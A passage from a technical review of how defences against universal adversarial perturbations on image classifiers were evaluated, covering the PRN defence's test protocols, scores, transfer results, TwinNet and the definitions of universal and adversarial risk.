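A more serious weakness is that the cap compares perturbations two at a time, while the defence trains on 20 of them together. A held-out perturbation can be nearly at right angles to each training perturbation and still consist largely of a mixture of them. To see how much, scale all perturbations to length one. Suppose that the held-out perturbation $w$ has the same inner product $c$ with each of $n$ training perturbations $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and that any two of these have the inner product $a$ with each other. By symmetry, the part of $w$ that lies in their span (the set of all their weighted sums) points along the plain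 sum $u = v_1+\dots+v_n$. Since $\langle w,u\rangle = nc$ and $\|u\|_2^2 = n\,(1+(n-1)a)$, the share of the squared length of $w$ in the span is

$$\frac{\langle w,u\rangle^2}{\|u\|_2^2} = \frac{n c^2}{1+(n-1)a}.$$

With n = 20 and c = 0.15, the numerator is 0.45. The result then depends on how much the training perturbations overlap with one another:

| Inner product between training perturbations | Share of the held-out perturbation's squared length in their span | Length left if that part is removed |
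|---|---|---|
| −0.029 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 45% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 92% |
| 0.15 | 12% | 94% |

If the 20 training perturbations are at right angles to one another, 45% of the held-out perturbation's squared length lies in directions they cover. If they also have inner products of 0.15 with one another, the figure is only about 12%, because the 20 overlaps are largely the same overlap counted repeatedly. If their inner products with one another are slightly negative, the held-out perturbation can be their sum, scaled to length one. It would then contain no new direction, even though every pair in the set satisfies the cap.

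Perturbations from the original attack are unlikely to be arranged this way. If every inner product in the set were 0.1, the highest value consistent with the 2016 measurements, only 7% of the held-out perturbation's squared length would lie in the span. That is still far more than chance, as a random vector has on average about 0.013% of its squared length in any given 20 directions.

These percentages do not directly measure how hard the test was, because the PRN does not work by deleting 20 directions. But they show that the cap alone cannot establish how new a test perturbation is. An evaluator could easily measure this by subtracting from each held-out perturbation its projection onto the span of the training perturbations and computing the size of the remainder. Scaling the remainder back up to the norm bound and measuring its fooling ratio would show whether the new part can fool the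 classifier on its own.

### Shifted copies and familiar textures

A shifted copy of a pattern, such as stripes moved by a quarter of their period, can also count as new under the cap. This may matter because later experiments suggest that some patterns still affect the classifier after being shifted.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, built universal perturbations from a single wave. For convolutional networks simplified to be linear, they proved that the most damaging input directions are single waves or combinations of a few. On real ImageNet networks, one wave changed about 40% of the predicted labels at an ℓ∞ bound of 10 and about 70% at a bound of 20. They describe these perturbations as shift-invariant. Such a wave would not have qualified for the 2018 set, because its rate at the usual bound of 10 is about half the 0.8 minimum.

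Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested whether targeted perturbations, which push images into one class chosen by the attacker, still work after being shifted. Using a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, they moved each perturbation across the image, wrapping it around at the edges, and measured how often it still produced the target class. For perturbations made for single images, the success rate fell to the chance level of 10% once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations also worked less often when shifted, but they stayed above chance over shifts of various sizes.

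The researchers also sketch why this should happen. A universal perturbation works on most photographs, including photographs shifted to the right. If the classifier mostly ignores the position of objects, moving the perturbed photograph back to the left will not change the classifier's answer. The photograph is then in its original place but the perturbation has shifted left, so the shifted perturbation must work too. The argument is only approximate, because real classifiers do not ignore position completely, and it does not show that a shifted copy would still reach a fooling ratio of 0.8.

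A shifted copy of a perturbation is hardly a new test for a defence like the PRN, which consists of convolution layers that apply the same small filters everywhere in the image. If the PRN has learned to remove a texture in one place, it will largely remove the same texture elsewhere, except near the edges. The original attack is unlikely to produce exact shifted copies, but it could produce perturbations with the same patterns in different places, and the cap would not exclude them.

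Park and colleagues computed several perturbations for the same target class from different starting points, and the results looked alike. Even when they added a penalty that pushed the perturbations' internal representations in the network towards right angles, the patterns stayed similar and mainly changed their arrangement. They therefore doubt that an inner product between pixels is the right measure of similarity, and disagree with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had taken low inner products as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues' perturbations all targeted one class, so they were more likely to resemble each other than the untargeted ones in the 2018 set. They got visibly more varied patterns when they trained a network on finer categories and targeted individual kinds of bird.

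Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced which labels GoogLeNet gave to images with untargeted perturbations. They found that most images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, even though the attack specified no target class. Two perturbations with a low inner product could therefore drive images towards the same wrong labels. Comparing the wrong labels that the training and test perturbations cause would be a useful second check of distinctness, but Akhtar and colleagues do not report this comparison.

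### From 20 training perturbations to 250

Twenty patterns are few for a network that sees 100,000 perturbed crops, since each would appear about 5,000 times. Akhtar, Liu and Mian expected the PRN to do better with more patterns but considered it infeasible to compute more than about 100 with the original attack. They report in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations (Supplementary material)* that a single perturbation takes several hours to compute for a network such as GoogLeNet. At three hours each, another 230 perturbations would take almost 29 days for one network and one norm.

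They therefore made 230 synthetic perturbations of each type by mixing the 20 originals, which brought each training set to 250. Making all 230 took an average of about one minute for the ℓ2 type and nearly ten for the ℓ∞ type. The idea comes from the 2017 analysis of curved decision boundaries. If the original perturbations lie along directions in which a network is vulnerable, mixtures of them should often fool it too.

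The mixing is a random walk. It starts from a blank pattern $s=0$ and repeatedly adds a short step along one of the training perturbations:

$$s \leftarrow s + z\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is a randomly chosen training perturbation scaled to length one, and $z$ is a random positive number. Since the walk only ever adds, each synthetic perturbation is a weighted sum of originals with no negative weights.

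For the ℓ2 type, $z$ is a random fraction of the remaining distance to the bound, $2000-\|s\|_2$, so the first few steps are usually the longest. The walk stops when the norm reaches 2,000. In exact arithmetic, the procedure as printed would never stop, because each step is shorter than the remaining distance. On a computer, rounding ends the walk once the norm is extremely close to 2,000.

For the ℓ∞ type, $z$ is a random number between 0 and 10, and the walk stops when any number in the pattern reaches 10. If the result's ℓ2 norm is below the average ℓ2 norm of the originals, the researchers discard it and start again. That average was about 2,850 for CaffeNet and VGG-F and about 2,400 for GoogLeNet.

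The second test is needed because mixing weakens ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ∞ perturbation gets much of its strength from changing a large share of the pixels by nearly the full 10. In a mixture, the pixels where the originals agree reach 10 first, and the walk stops while the changes to the other pixels are still small. For example, suppose two perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm, are at right angles to each other, and both change some pixel value by the full 10 in the same direction. An equal mixture has to stop at half of each, so its ℓ2 norm is only 71% of the originals'. Mixtures dominated by one original are therefore more likely to pass the test. Akhtar and colleagues say the ℓ∞ type took longer because of this extra condition.

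They show one synthetic perturbation of each type for CaffeNet next to the original it most resembles. The dot product between the two is 0.71 for the ℓ2 example and 0.83 for the ℓ∞ example. The square of each value is the share of the synthetic perturbation's squared length that lies along that original, which is about half for ℓ2 and more than two thirds for ℓ∞.

The value of 0.83 is hard to reconcile with the printed ℓ∞ procedure. A step has an ℓ2 length of at most 10, so the walk would need well over a thousand steps to reach a norm of 2,850. After that many steps, the 20 originals would have nearly equal weights, and the result's inner product with any one of them would stay below 0.5. The researchers' program probably took longer steps or differed in some other way, so anyone repeating the experiment from the printed description could get rather different training data. The test would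 be unaffected, because the five held-out perturbations of each type all come from the original attack.

The synthetic perturbations add much less variety than you might expect from their number. All 250 patterns lie in the span of the 20 originals, so they cover at most 20 independent directions. If 12% of a held-out perturbation's squared length lies in that span, mixing the originals produces nothing that covers the other 88%.

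The synthetic perturbations also fall short of the rules that Akhtar and colleagues set for the originals. Both examples have inner products far above the cap of 0.15. Any mixture without negative weights must exceed this cap if no two of the 20 originals have a negative inner product, because its inner product with at least one original is then at least $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. The researchers say that the synthetic perturbations generally fool the network less often than the originals. They call the fooling ratios acceptable but give no figures.

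Mixtures can still be useful in training. With 250 patterns, each appears on about 400 crops on average, so the PRN is less able to do well by memorising them. It has to handle the same directions in many combinations, and a held-out perturbation may contain a new one. Akhtar and colleagues report that adding the synthetic perturbations consistently made the PRN converge earlier and perform better, but they do not give scores for a PRN trained on the 20 originals alone.

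## 2018: test sets, scores and results of the held-out protocol

Akhtar and colleagues tested their defence with held-out perturbations and 10,000 unseen images. Their best-known result, a "success rate" of 97.5%, depends on which images they chose to perturb and how they scored the answers. On the same scale, a network with no defence scores about 60%.

### The PRN and its detector

The PRN is a small convolutional network that takes a 224 × 224-pixel colour image and returns another of the same size. Its first layer turns the three colour channels into 64 feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values. Five two-layer blocks process these maps, and two final layers reduce them to 16 maps and then to three colour channels. If every layer uses 3 × 3 filters, as the first and the last two do, each output pixel depends on only a 27 × 27-pixel window of the input. The PRN therefore relies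 on local texture and cannot compare the whole image with a stored pattern, which may partly explain why it works against perturbations that were not in its training data.

Akhtar and colleagues trained the PRN in front of the classifier and left the classifier's weights unchanged. They adjusted the PRN until the classifier gave each crop, clean or perturbed, the label it had originally given the clean crop. Under this objective, the PRN can alter the picture in any way that leads to that label and doesn't have to reproduce the clean photograph.

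The detector subtracts the PRN's output from its input, converts the difference to greyscale and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, then uses the logarithms of the waves' strengths to decide whether the image is perturbed. If it is, the network classifies the PRN's output. Otherwise, it classifies the original image. Most clean images therefore avoid an unnecessary correction, which the researchers found could reduce accuracy by 1–2%.

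### Two test sets

Under Protocol A, each of the 10,000 test images had a 50% chance of receiving one of the five held-out perturbations. This represents an attacker who adds a perturbation without knowing whether the network would classify the clean image correctly, such as someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens.

For Protocol B, Akhtar and colleagues first discarded every clean image that the undefended network misclassified, then perturbed about half of the rest. The attacker in this protocol wants the network to misclassify images it would otherwise get right. GoogLeNet classifies 69.3% of the clean test images correctly, so its Protocol B set has about 6,930 images.

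Scores are higher under Protocol A because it gives credit for lucky corrections. An imperfectly repaired image may get a new label, and if the old label was wrong, the new one is sometimes right. Let $a$ be the undefended network's accuracy on clean images, $s$ the share of its correct labels that survive the test, and $g$ the share of its mistakes that turn into correct labels. Protocol B measures $s$, while Protocol A, which divides the accuracy in the test by $a$, measures

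$$\frac{a s+(1-a)g}{a} = s+\frac{1-a}{a}\,g .$$

GoogLeNet's defence rate (the score for the PRN and detector together) against ℓ2 perturbations was 97.4% under Protocol A and 94.8% under Protocol B. The gap of 2.6 points implies that about 6% of the network's original mistakes were corrected.

Akhtar and colleagues note that the protocols would agree exactly for a network with perfect clean accuracy, and they expect larger gaps between the protocols for less accurate networks. Their results only partly follow this pattern. CaffeNet is slightly less accurate than VGG-F, but VGG-F has the larger gaps because $g$ also differs between networks.

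Protocol B better measures the harm done to correct answers, while Protocol A is closer to what the owner of a deployed system would observe.

### Four scores

Let acc(·) be the classifier's accuracy on a set of images. Write $I_c$ for the clean test images, $I_\rho$ for the perturbed ones and $\hat I_\rho$ for the perturbed ones after the PRN has processed them. $\hat I_{\rho/c}$ is the half-clean, half-perturbed mix when the PRN processes every image, and $\hat I$ is the same mix when it processes only those that the detector flags. The four scores, in per cent, are

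$$\text{PRN-gain} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\hat I_\rho)-\mathrm{acc}(I_\rho)}{\mathrm{acc}(\hat I_\rho)}\times 100,$$

$$\text{PRN-restoration} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\hat I_{\rho/c})}{\mathrm{acc}(I_c)}\times 100,$$

$$\text{Detection rate} = \text{the detector's accuracy on the mix},$$

$$\text{Defence rate} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\hat I)}{\mathrm{acc}(I_c)}\times 100 .$$

PRN-gain measures improvement only on perturbed images. Its denominator is the accuracy after correction, which makes it easy to misread. A poor defence that raised accuracy from 1% to 4% would have a gain of 75%, whereas a perfect one that raised it from 26% to 69% would have a gain of only 62%. The gain therefore depends heavily on how much the perturbation had lowered accuracy. When the defence was trained and tested on ℓ∞ perturbations, VGG-F had the highest gain of the three networks (84.1%) but the lowest restoration (90.3%),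 while GoogLeNet had the lowest gain (73.9%) and the highest restoration (95.6%).

PRN-restoration, which later papers call restoration accuracy, also falls when a defence damages clean images. Akhtar and colleagues included clean images because nobody knows in advance whether an incoming image is perturbed.

The detection rate counts false alarms and misses equally, although their consequences are very different. After a false alarm, a clean image goes through the PRN, which rarely changes its label, but after a miss, a perturbed image goes straight to the undefended classifier. Random guessing would score 50%.

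The defence rate measures the whole system, including the effects of the detector's mistakes. It is the score closest to what a user would experience, but the half-clean mix causes a problem for it.

### Why an undefended network scores 60%

Half the images in the mix are clean, and an undefended network has no trouble with those. Suppose a system keeps a fraction $c$ of the original accuracy on clean images and a fraction $p$ on perturbed ones. Its restoration accuracy or defence rate is then

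$$R=\frac{c+p}{2}.$$

Without a defence, $c = 1$ and $R$ cannot fall below 50%, even if the perturbation makes every answer wrong. In the measurements of Borkar and colleagues, undefended CaffeNet had an accuracy of 56.4% on clean images and 10.9% under an ℓ∞ perturbation. Its score is therefore

$$R=\frac{(0.564+0.109)/2}{0.564}\approx 0.60 .$$

The useful part of the scale for CaffeNet thus runs from about 60% to 100%. The defended network had a defence rate of 95.2% against ℓ∞ perturbations under Protocol A. If the defence did not reduce accuracy on clean images, $p = 2 \times 0.952 - 1 = 0.904$, so the network kept about 90% of its clean accuracy on perturbed images, for an accuracy of roughly 51%. The loss of about 10% is twice the defence rate's shortfall from 100%. The defended network still did much better than the undefended one, which kept only 19%.

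The assumption that clean images lost no accuracy is nearly right for the defence rate, because the detector leaves most of them unchanged, but slightly off for PRN-restoration. In the supplementary material, Akhtar and colleagues report that GoogLeNet with the PRN reached 65.97% accuracy when all 10,000 test images were perturbed by the ℓ2 patterns, or 95.2% of its clean accuracy. The restoration score on the mix of clean and perturbed images was 97.0%, so the clean half must have kept about 98.8% of its accuracy, which is consistent with the small loss they report.

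The same figures indicate how strong the attack was. A PRN-gain of 77.0% and an accuracy of 65.97% after correction imply an accuracy of about 15% before correction. Borkar and colleagues later computed their own ℓ2 perturbations for GoogLeNet under the same minimum fooling ratio, and their score of 0.682 for the undefended network implies an accuracy of about 25%. Perturbations that meet the same minimum fooling ratio can evidently differ a good deal in strength, so restoration scores from separate sets of perturbations are not strictly comparable.

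### Results on three networks

Akhtar and colleagues tested each version of the defence on both types of perturbation. The table gives their scores in per cent. The restoration and detection figures are for Protocol A, and detection rates under Protocol B are almost identical.

| Network | Trained on | Tested on | PRN-restoration | Detection rate | Defence rate, Protocol A | Defence rate, Protocol B |
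|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 95.6 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 97.5 | 94.9 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 93.8 | 81.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 93.6 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 92.2 | 84.2 | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 91.7 | 97.9 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
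| VGG-F | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| VGG-F | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 90.3 | 98.6 | 92.2 | 87.9 |
| VGG-F | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 88.8 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 85.9 |
| VGG-F | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 89.1 |

The 97.5% in the abstract is the highest of these 24 defence rates, achieved by GoogLeNet under Protocol A with a defence trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and tested on ℓ2 ones. The abstract on the conference website gives "up to 96.4%", and Akhtar and colleagues do not explain the difference there. Neither figure is the share of attacks that the defence stopped. Under Protocol B, the same GoogLeNet defence scored 94.9%. If the defence did not reduce accuracy on clean images, the system therefore misclassified about 10% of the perturbed images that the network had classified correctly when they were clean. For the lowest score in the table, VGG-F's 85.9%, the same calculation gives about 28%.

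The defence usually worked almost as well when the norm changed between training and testing. The largest drop in the Protocol A defence rate was 5.5 points, for VGG-F on ℓ2 perturbations, and in two cases the defence trained on the other norm did slightly better. These results suggest that the choice of norm matters little, but both types of perturbation came from the same attack on the same network.

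Detection suffered more. The detection rate on GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations fell from 98.5% with the detector trained on that type to 81.3% with the one trained on ℓ2. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations having a smaller ℓ2 norm than the other two networks'. The norm cannot be the whole explanation, because these perturbations average about 2,400, which is still larger than the 2,000 of those used to train the ℓ2 detector. CaffeNet had a similar problem in the other direction, with a detection rate on ℓ2 perturbations of 98.1% for the detector trained on ℓ2 but only 84.2% for the one trained on ℓ∞.

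GoogLeNet's detection rate dropped because the detector missed many perturbed images. The ℓ2-trained detector misclassified 5.4% of an equal mix of clean and ℓ2-perturbed images, so its false-alarm rate on clean images was at most 10.8%. That rate should stay the same when the perturbations change. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the detector misclassified 18.7% of the mix, so its false-alarm and miss rates added up to 37.4%. It must therefore have missed at least a quarter of the ℓ∞-perturbed images.

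The defence rate was still 94.3%. If the misses had been unrelated to whether the perturbation fooled the classifier, the rate should have been between 82% and 86%, given the reported gain and restoration. The actual rate may have been higher because the detector mostly missed images on which the perturbation did not fool the classifier. Separate counts of misses and false alarms would show whether this is right, but Akhtar and colleagues report only the combined rate.

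### Using a defence trained for another network

Computing perturbations for a large network is slow, so a PRN that also protected other networks would save a lot of work. Akhtar and colleagues checked this by training the PRN on perturbations computed for one network and testing it on perturbations computed for another. Their captions don't make clear which of the two networks the PRN was protecting.

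The classifier was probably the network that the test perturbations came from. A PRN trained on GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations and tested on CaffeNet's had a restoration score of 69.3%. If the classifier was GoogLeNet, the PRN did serious harm. Borkar and colleagues found that undefended GoogLeNet has an accuracy of 51.9% under CaffeNet's perturbation, compared with 68.6% on clean images, which corresponds to a restoration accuracy of 88%. If the classifier was CaffeNet, 69.3% is an improvement on about 60% without the PRN. This also fits the abstract's claim that a PRN trained for one network defends another.

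The next table gives the ℓ∞ defence rates under Protocol A, in per cent, alongside the undefended scores that Borkar and colleagues measured with their own perturbations. It is based on the assumption that the classifier was the network the test perturbations came from.

| Classifier and source of test perturbations | Undefended | Defence trained for VGG-F | Defence trained for CaffeNet | Defence trained for GoogLeNet |
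|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 62.8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 74.8 |
| CaffeNet | 59.6 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.1 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 96.4 |

Defences transferred well between CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have similar designs. The defence trained for GoogLeNet did much worse on the other two. CaffeNet's score of 73.8% means it kept less than half of its clean accuracy on perturbed images. Under Protocol B, the score fell to 69.2%. The abstract describes the success rate on another network as "comparable", which is too generous for this combination.

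Akhtar and colleagues conjecture that the defence transfers because the perturbations also transfer. The weak results with GoogLeNet's perturbations are consistent with this, since those perturbations fooled other networks comparatively rarely in the 2016 experiments.

### Comparison with compression, and an unfamiliar attack

Akhtar and colleagues tested whether the PRN did better than a simpler defence, DCT compression, which removes an image's weakest frequency components and some of the perturbation with them. They added the five ℓ2 test perturbations to all 10,000 images and tried several compression thresholds. The best threshold gave GoogLeNet an accuracy of 47.91%, compared with 65.97% for the PRN and 69.30% on clean images. Undefended accuracy was about 15%, so compression recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and the PRN about 94%.

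The comparison favoured compression because the researchers report its best result on the test images themselves. It also favoured the PRN, which had trained on perturbations from the same attack. Compression uses no information about any attack, so it should work about as well on unfamiliar patterns.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) tested this second point in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack searches for a pattern that makes the network's internal values as large as possible at every layer, rather than one that pushes images across decision boundaries. It can do this with or without real images. They ran the PRN on GoogLeNet using the PRN developers' code and compared it with standard image treatments, including JPEG compression and bilateral smoothing, a blur that preserves edges. The table shows results for the version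 of their attack that uses real images. Figures are in per cent, and a lower fooling ratio is better for the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling ratio, original universal attack | Fooling ratio, attack by Mopuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 78.5 | 83.54 |
| PRN | 68.90 | 21.35 | 52.50 |
| JPEG, quality 75% | 67.50 | 42.62 | 61.38 |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 64.16 | 31.40 | 44.62 |
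| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28 | 22.74 | 22.34 |

The PRN had the lowest fooling ratio of any defence in the comparison against the original attack, and it reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. This independently confirms the main result of 2018. But its fooling ratio more than doubled on the unfamiliar attack, whereas smoothing worked equally well on both. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the PRN provides "scarce security" against methods it was not trained on, and that various simple treatments outperform it.

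That verdict is a little harsh, because the PRN still lowered the fooling ratio of the new attack by 31 points, and bilateral smoothing scored better but reduced clean accuracy by more than nine points. However, the result shows the main limit of the held-out protocol. The new attack computed its perturbations for ordinary GoogLeNet and took no account of the PRN, so an attacker could fool the system on half of all images just by using a different algorithm, without knowing anything about the defence.

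The 21.35% also shows that, despite a high restoration score, a system that keeps more than 90% of its accuracy can still change its answer on one perturbed image in five. This is possible because changing a label that was already wrong does not reduce accuracy.

### What five perturbations can establish

Ten thousand images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence, and part of that sampling error cancels when the score compares the same photographs with and without the attack. The 0.1-point difference between GoogLeNet's two ℓ2 scores is within that error, but VGG-F's 5.5-point drop across norms is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

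Akhtar and colleagues tested each defence on only five perturbations of each type, with about 1,000 images per perturbation under Protocol A. They report just the average, which can hide a perturbation that the defence handles badly. CaffeNet's defence rate of 95.2% implies that the network kept about 90% of its accuracy on perturbed images. It could have kept about 90% under every perturbation, or all of its accuracy under four of them and only 52% under the fifth. The difference matters because an attacker who finds one effective perturbation can use it on every image.

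Individual scores would have helped, but five perturbations would still have been too few to rule out exceptions. If a defence handles all five well, and they are a random sample of what the attack can produce, the share of perturbations that would defeat it could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. With a share that high, there would be a 5% chance of drawing five harmless ones ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The consistent averages over three networks and two norms make such a high share less likely. Even so, an evaluator with limited time would learn more from additional perturbations than from additional images.

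Both calculations concern perturbations computed for the undefended classifier. Akhtar and colleagues never computed one against the PRN and classifier together. They could have run the original attack on the combination, since the attack needs gradients and the PRN's training already passes gradients through both networks.

### Can the defence stay secret?

Against such an attacker, Akhtar and colleagues rely on keeping the PRN secret and, if that fails, on the detector. The PRN can stay secret even when the classifier is a public network, because it is a separate component placed in front of the classifier.

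Security researchers have long distrusted secrecy of this kind. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century writer on military communication, argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes secrecy as one measure among many from secrecy as the main protection. Secrecy is the PRN's main protection against an attacker who would otherwise compute a perturbation for the defended system. The detector is a second protection, but it has not been tested against such an attacker.

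Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets, such as passwords. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a defence may keep values secret if they are easy to replace and impossible to extract, but it is not reasonable to assume that the algorithm will stay secret. The PRN's algorithm is public, so only its trained weights could qualify. An owner could replace them by retraining, but nobody has shown that a perturbation that defeats one PRN would fail against the next. An attacker may not need the weights either. They could follow the published method to train their own PRN and compute a perturbation against that copy, which might transfer to the original, as universal perturbations often do between networks.

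The claim that stronger perturbations are easier to detect is plausible if "stronger" means larger. However, an attacker with access to the defence would keep to the same norm bound and look for a more effective pattern within it. They could also use the detector during the search to reject patterns that trigger it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that ten earlier detectors all failed once the attacker optimised against them. Those attacks made a separate perturbation for each image. Evading a detector with one pattern on thousands of images is harder, so the result suggests that the PRN's detector could fail but doesn't prove it.

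Detecting a perturbation computed against the PRN would not be enough, because the system passes flagged images to the PRN instead of rejecting them, and the PRN fails to remove such a perturbation. When Borkar and colleagues later raised the ℓ∞ bound from 10 to 15 on CaffeNet, adding the detector improved the PRN's restoration accuracy only from 0.603 to 0.604.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes models that have few adversarial examples from models that have many which a particular attacker fails to find, and calls the latter property "obscurity" to that attacker. Either kind of model can get a high held-out score, because no attacker in the held-out protocol searches for the defended system's weaknesses.

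Expectations for evaluating defences were already changing when the PRN paper appeared at CVPR in June 2018. Four months earlier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had said that any proposal for a defence needs to include an attempt at an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of it. By 2021 Akhtar himself was describing this as the emerging convention in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a survey he co-wrote. The survey recounts how one group of researchers broke thirteen recently published defences, and it advises designing such attacks by hand for each defence. Borkar and colleagues did not need a custom attack to defeat the PRN. With access to its gradients, they used the original universal attack to reach a fooling ratio of 0.87 on CaffeNet.

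## 2018 and 2019: testing retrained networks with recomputed perturbations

Unlike the PRN, retraining changes the classifier itself, so an attacker who obtains the network's weights already has the defence. Retraining also makes old perturbations less informative, because they were computed for the previous weights and replaying them is a transfer test from the old network to the new one. Several groups who retrained networks in 2018 and 2019 therefore computed a new perturbation against each finished network, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had done with VGG-F.

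### Training on a fixed pool

Mummadi and colleagues suspect that VGG-F overfitted to its fixed pool of ten perturbations, and they make the same criticism of a later method. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) adds a new perturbation to the pool after each round of training but never updates the perturbations already in it. Between rounds, training does not penalise new weaknesses to perturbations outside the pool. Mummadi and colleagues do not isolate the effect of this overfitting in an experiment.

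The obvious remedy is to compute a fresh universal perturbation for every mini-batch, the small group of images used in one training step. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that if the attack needs $N$ steps, training can take $N+1$ times as long as usual. The new retraining methods avoided this slowdown by using fast gradient attacks, which the researchers could then also use for testing.

### How TwinNet was tested

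Mummadi and colleagues criticise both TwinNet and the PRN for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. *TwinNet* (Ruan and Dai, 2018) detects perturbed images by placing a "shadow classifier" next to the original one. The two share the layers that extract features, but Ruan and Dai retrain the shadow's final layers on pairs of clean and perturbed images, where both images carry the wrong label that the original network gives to the perturbed one. The two classifiers should therefore agree on a perturbed image and disagree on a clean one, because the shadow still gives the clean image the wrong label.

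The detector measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, with a threshold of 0.45. According to the researchers' explanation, a high cosine should mean a perturbed image, but the printed rule rejects images with a low cosine. This is presumably a misprint.

To test TwinNet, Ruan and Dai downloaded six perturbations published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one for each of six networks, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The caption of one of their plots shows that the attacker used the same perturbation as in training, which makes this the replay test, the easiest one available. TwinNet detected from 66.6% (VGG-F) to 76.8% (VGG-16) of the perturbed images and wrongly rejected about 6% of clean ones.

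Ruan and Dai also report that TwinNet cut GoogLeNet's fooling ratio from 78.9% to 26.7%, but the two figures measure different things. The "before" figures for all six networks match those in the 2016 paper to the decimal, so they probably come from there. The "after" figures are TwinNet's miss rates, in which every undetected image counts as fooled. If the 78.9% also holds for the test images, 21.1% of the perturbed images kept their labels, and some of those may have gone undetected. The share that both escaped detection and changed label could then be anywhere from 5.6% to 26.7%.

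A transfer test came closer to using held-out perturbations. Ruan and Dai attacked the TwinNet for GoogLeNet with the perturbations for the other five networks, and the TwinNet detected 70.3% of the perturbed images on average. The detection rate was lowest for VGG-F's perturbation, at 58.8%.

Neither test involved an attacker who knew about TwinNet. Ruan and Dai acknowledge that attackers can often adjust a perturbation to fool a classifier and its detector together. They argue that this is harder with TwinNet because its two classifiers behave in opposite ways, but they did not test this. A thesis on a different detector, *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*, reports that universal perturbations built with knowledge of that detector can evade it and still fool the classifier. This suggests the risk is real, though it doesn't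 prove that TwinNet would fail.

### Expected, universal and adversarial risk

To say what a test against a knowledgeable attacker should measure, Mummadi and colleagues define three kinds of risk. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss on an image $x$ with true label $y$. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Then

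$$\rho_{\text{exp}}=\mathbb E\big[L(x,y)\big],$$

$$\rho_{\text{uni}}(\mathcal S)=\sup_{v\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[L(x+v,y)\big],$$

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(\mathcal S)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{v\in\mathcal S}L(x+v,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over images and sup is the highest value that the attacker can reach or approach. Expected risk is the average loss on clean images. For universal risk the attacker picks one perturbation for all images, and for adversarial risk a separate one for each.

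If $\mathcal S$ contains the zero perturbation, which leaves images unchanged, the three are always in the same order:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}}\;\le\;\rho_{\text{uni}}(\mathcal S)\;\le\;\rho_{\text{adv}}(\mathcal S).$$

The first inequality holds because choosing $v=0$ gives the attacker exactly the expected risk, so the best choice gives at least that much. For the second, the loss that any fixed perturbation $v_0$ in $\mathcal S$ causes on an image is at most the highest loss that any allowed perturbation causes there. Averaging over images gives $\mathbb E[L(x+v_0,y)]\le\rho_{\text{adv}}(\mathcal S)$. Since this holds for every $v_0$, it also holds for the supremum. Only the first inequality needs $\mathcal S$ to contain the zero perturbation. Without it, that inequality could fail if every allowed perturbation made images easier to classify.

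Suppose a classifier gets 2 of 10 clean images wrong, and an attacker can add pattern A, pattern B or nothing to the images. The classifier gets 5 wrong with pattern A and 6 with pattern B, and 9 of the 10 images are wrong under at least one of the three options. The expected risk is 0.2, the universal risk 0.6 and the adversarial risk 0.9.

An evaluator whose search finds only pattern A will report an error rate of 0.5 when the universal risk is 0.6. On real networks too, an attack produces one perturbation $\hat v$, and its error rate cannot exceed the universal risk, apart from sampling error on the test images. A weak search therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

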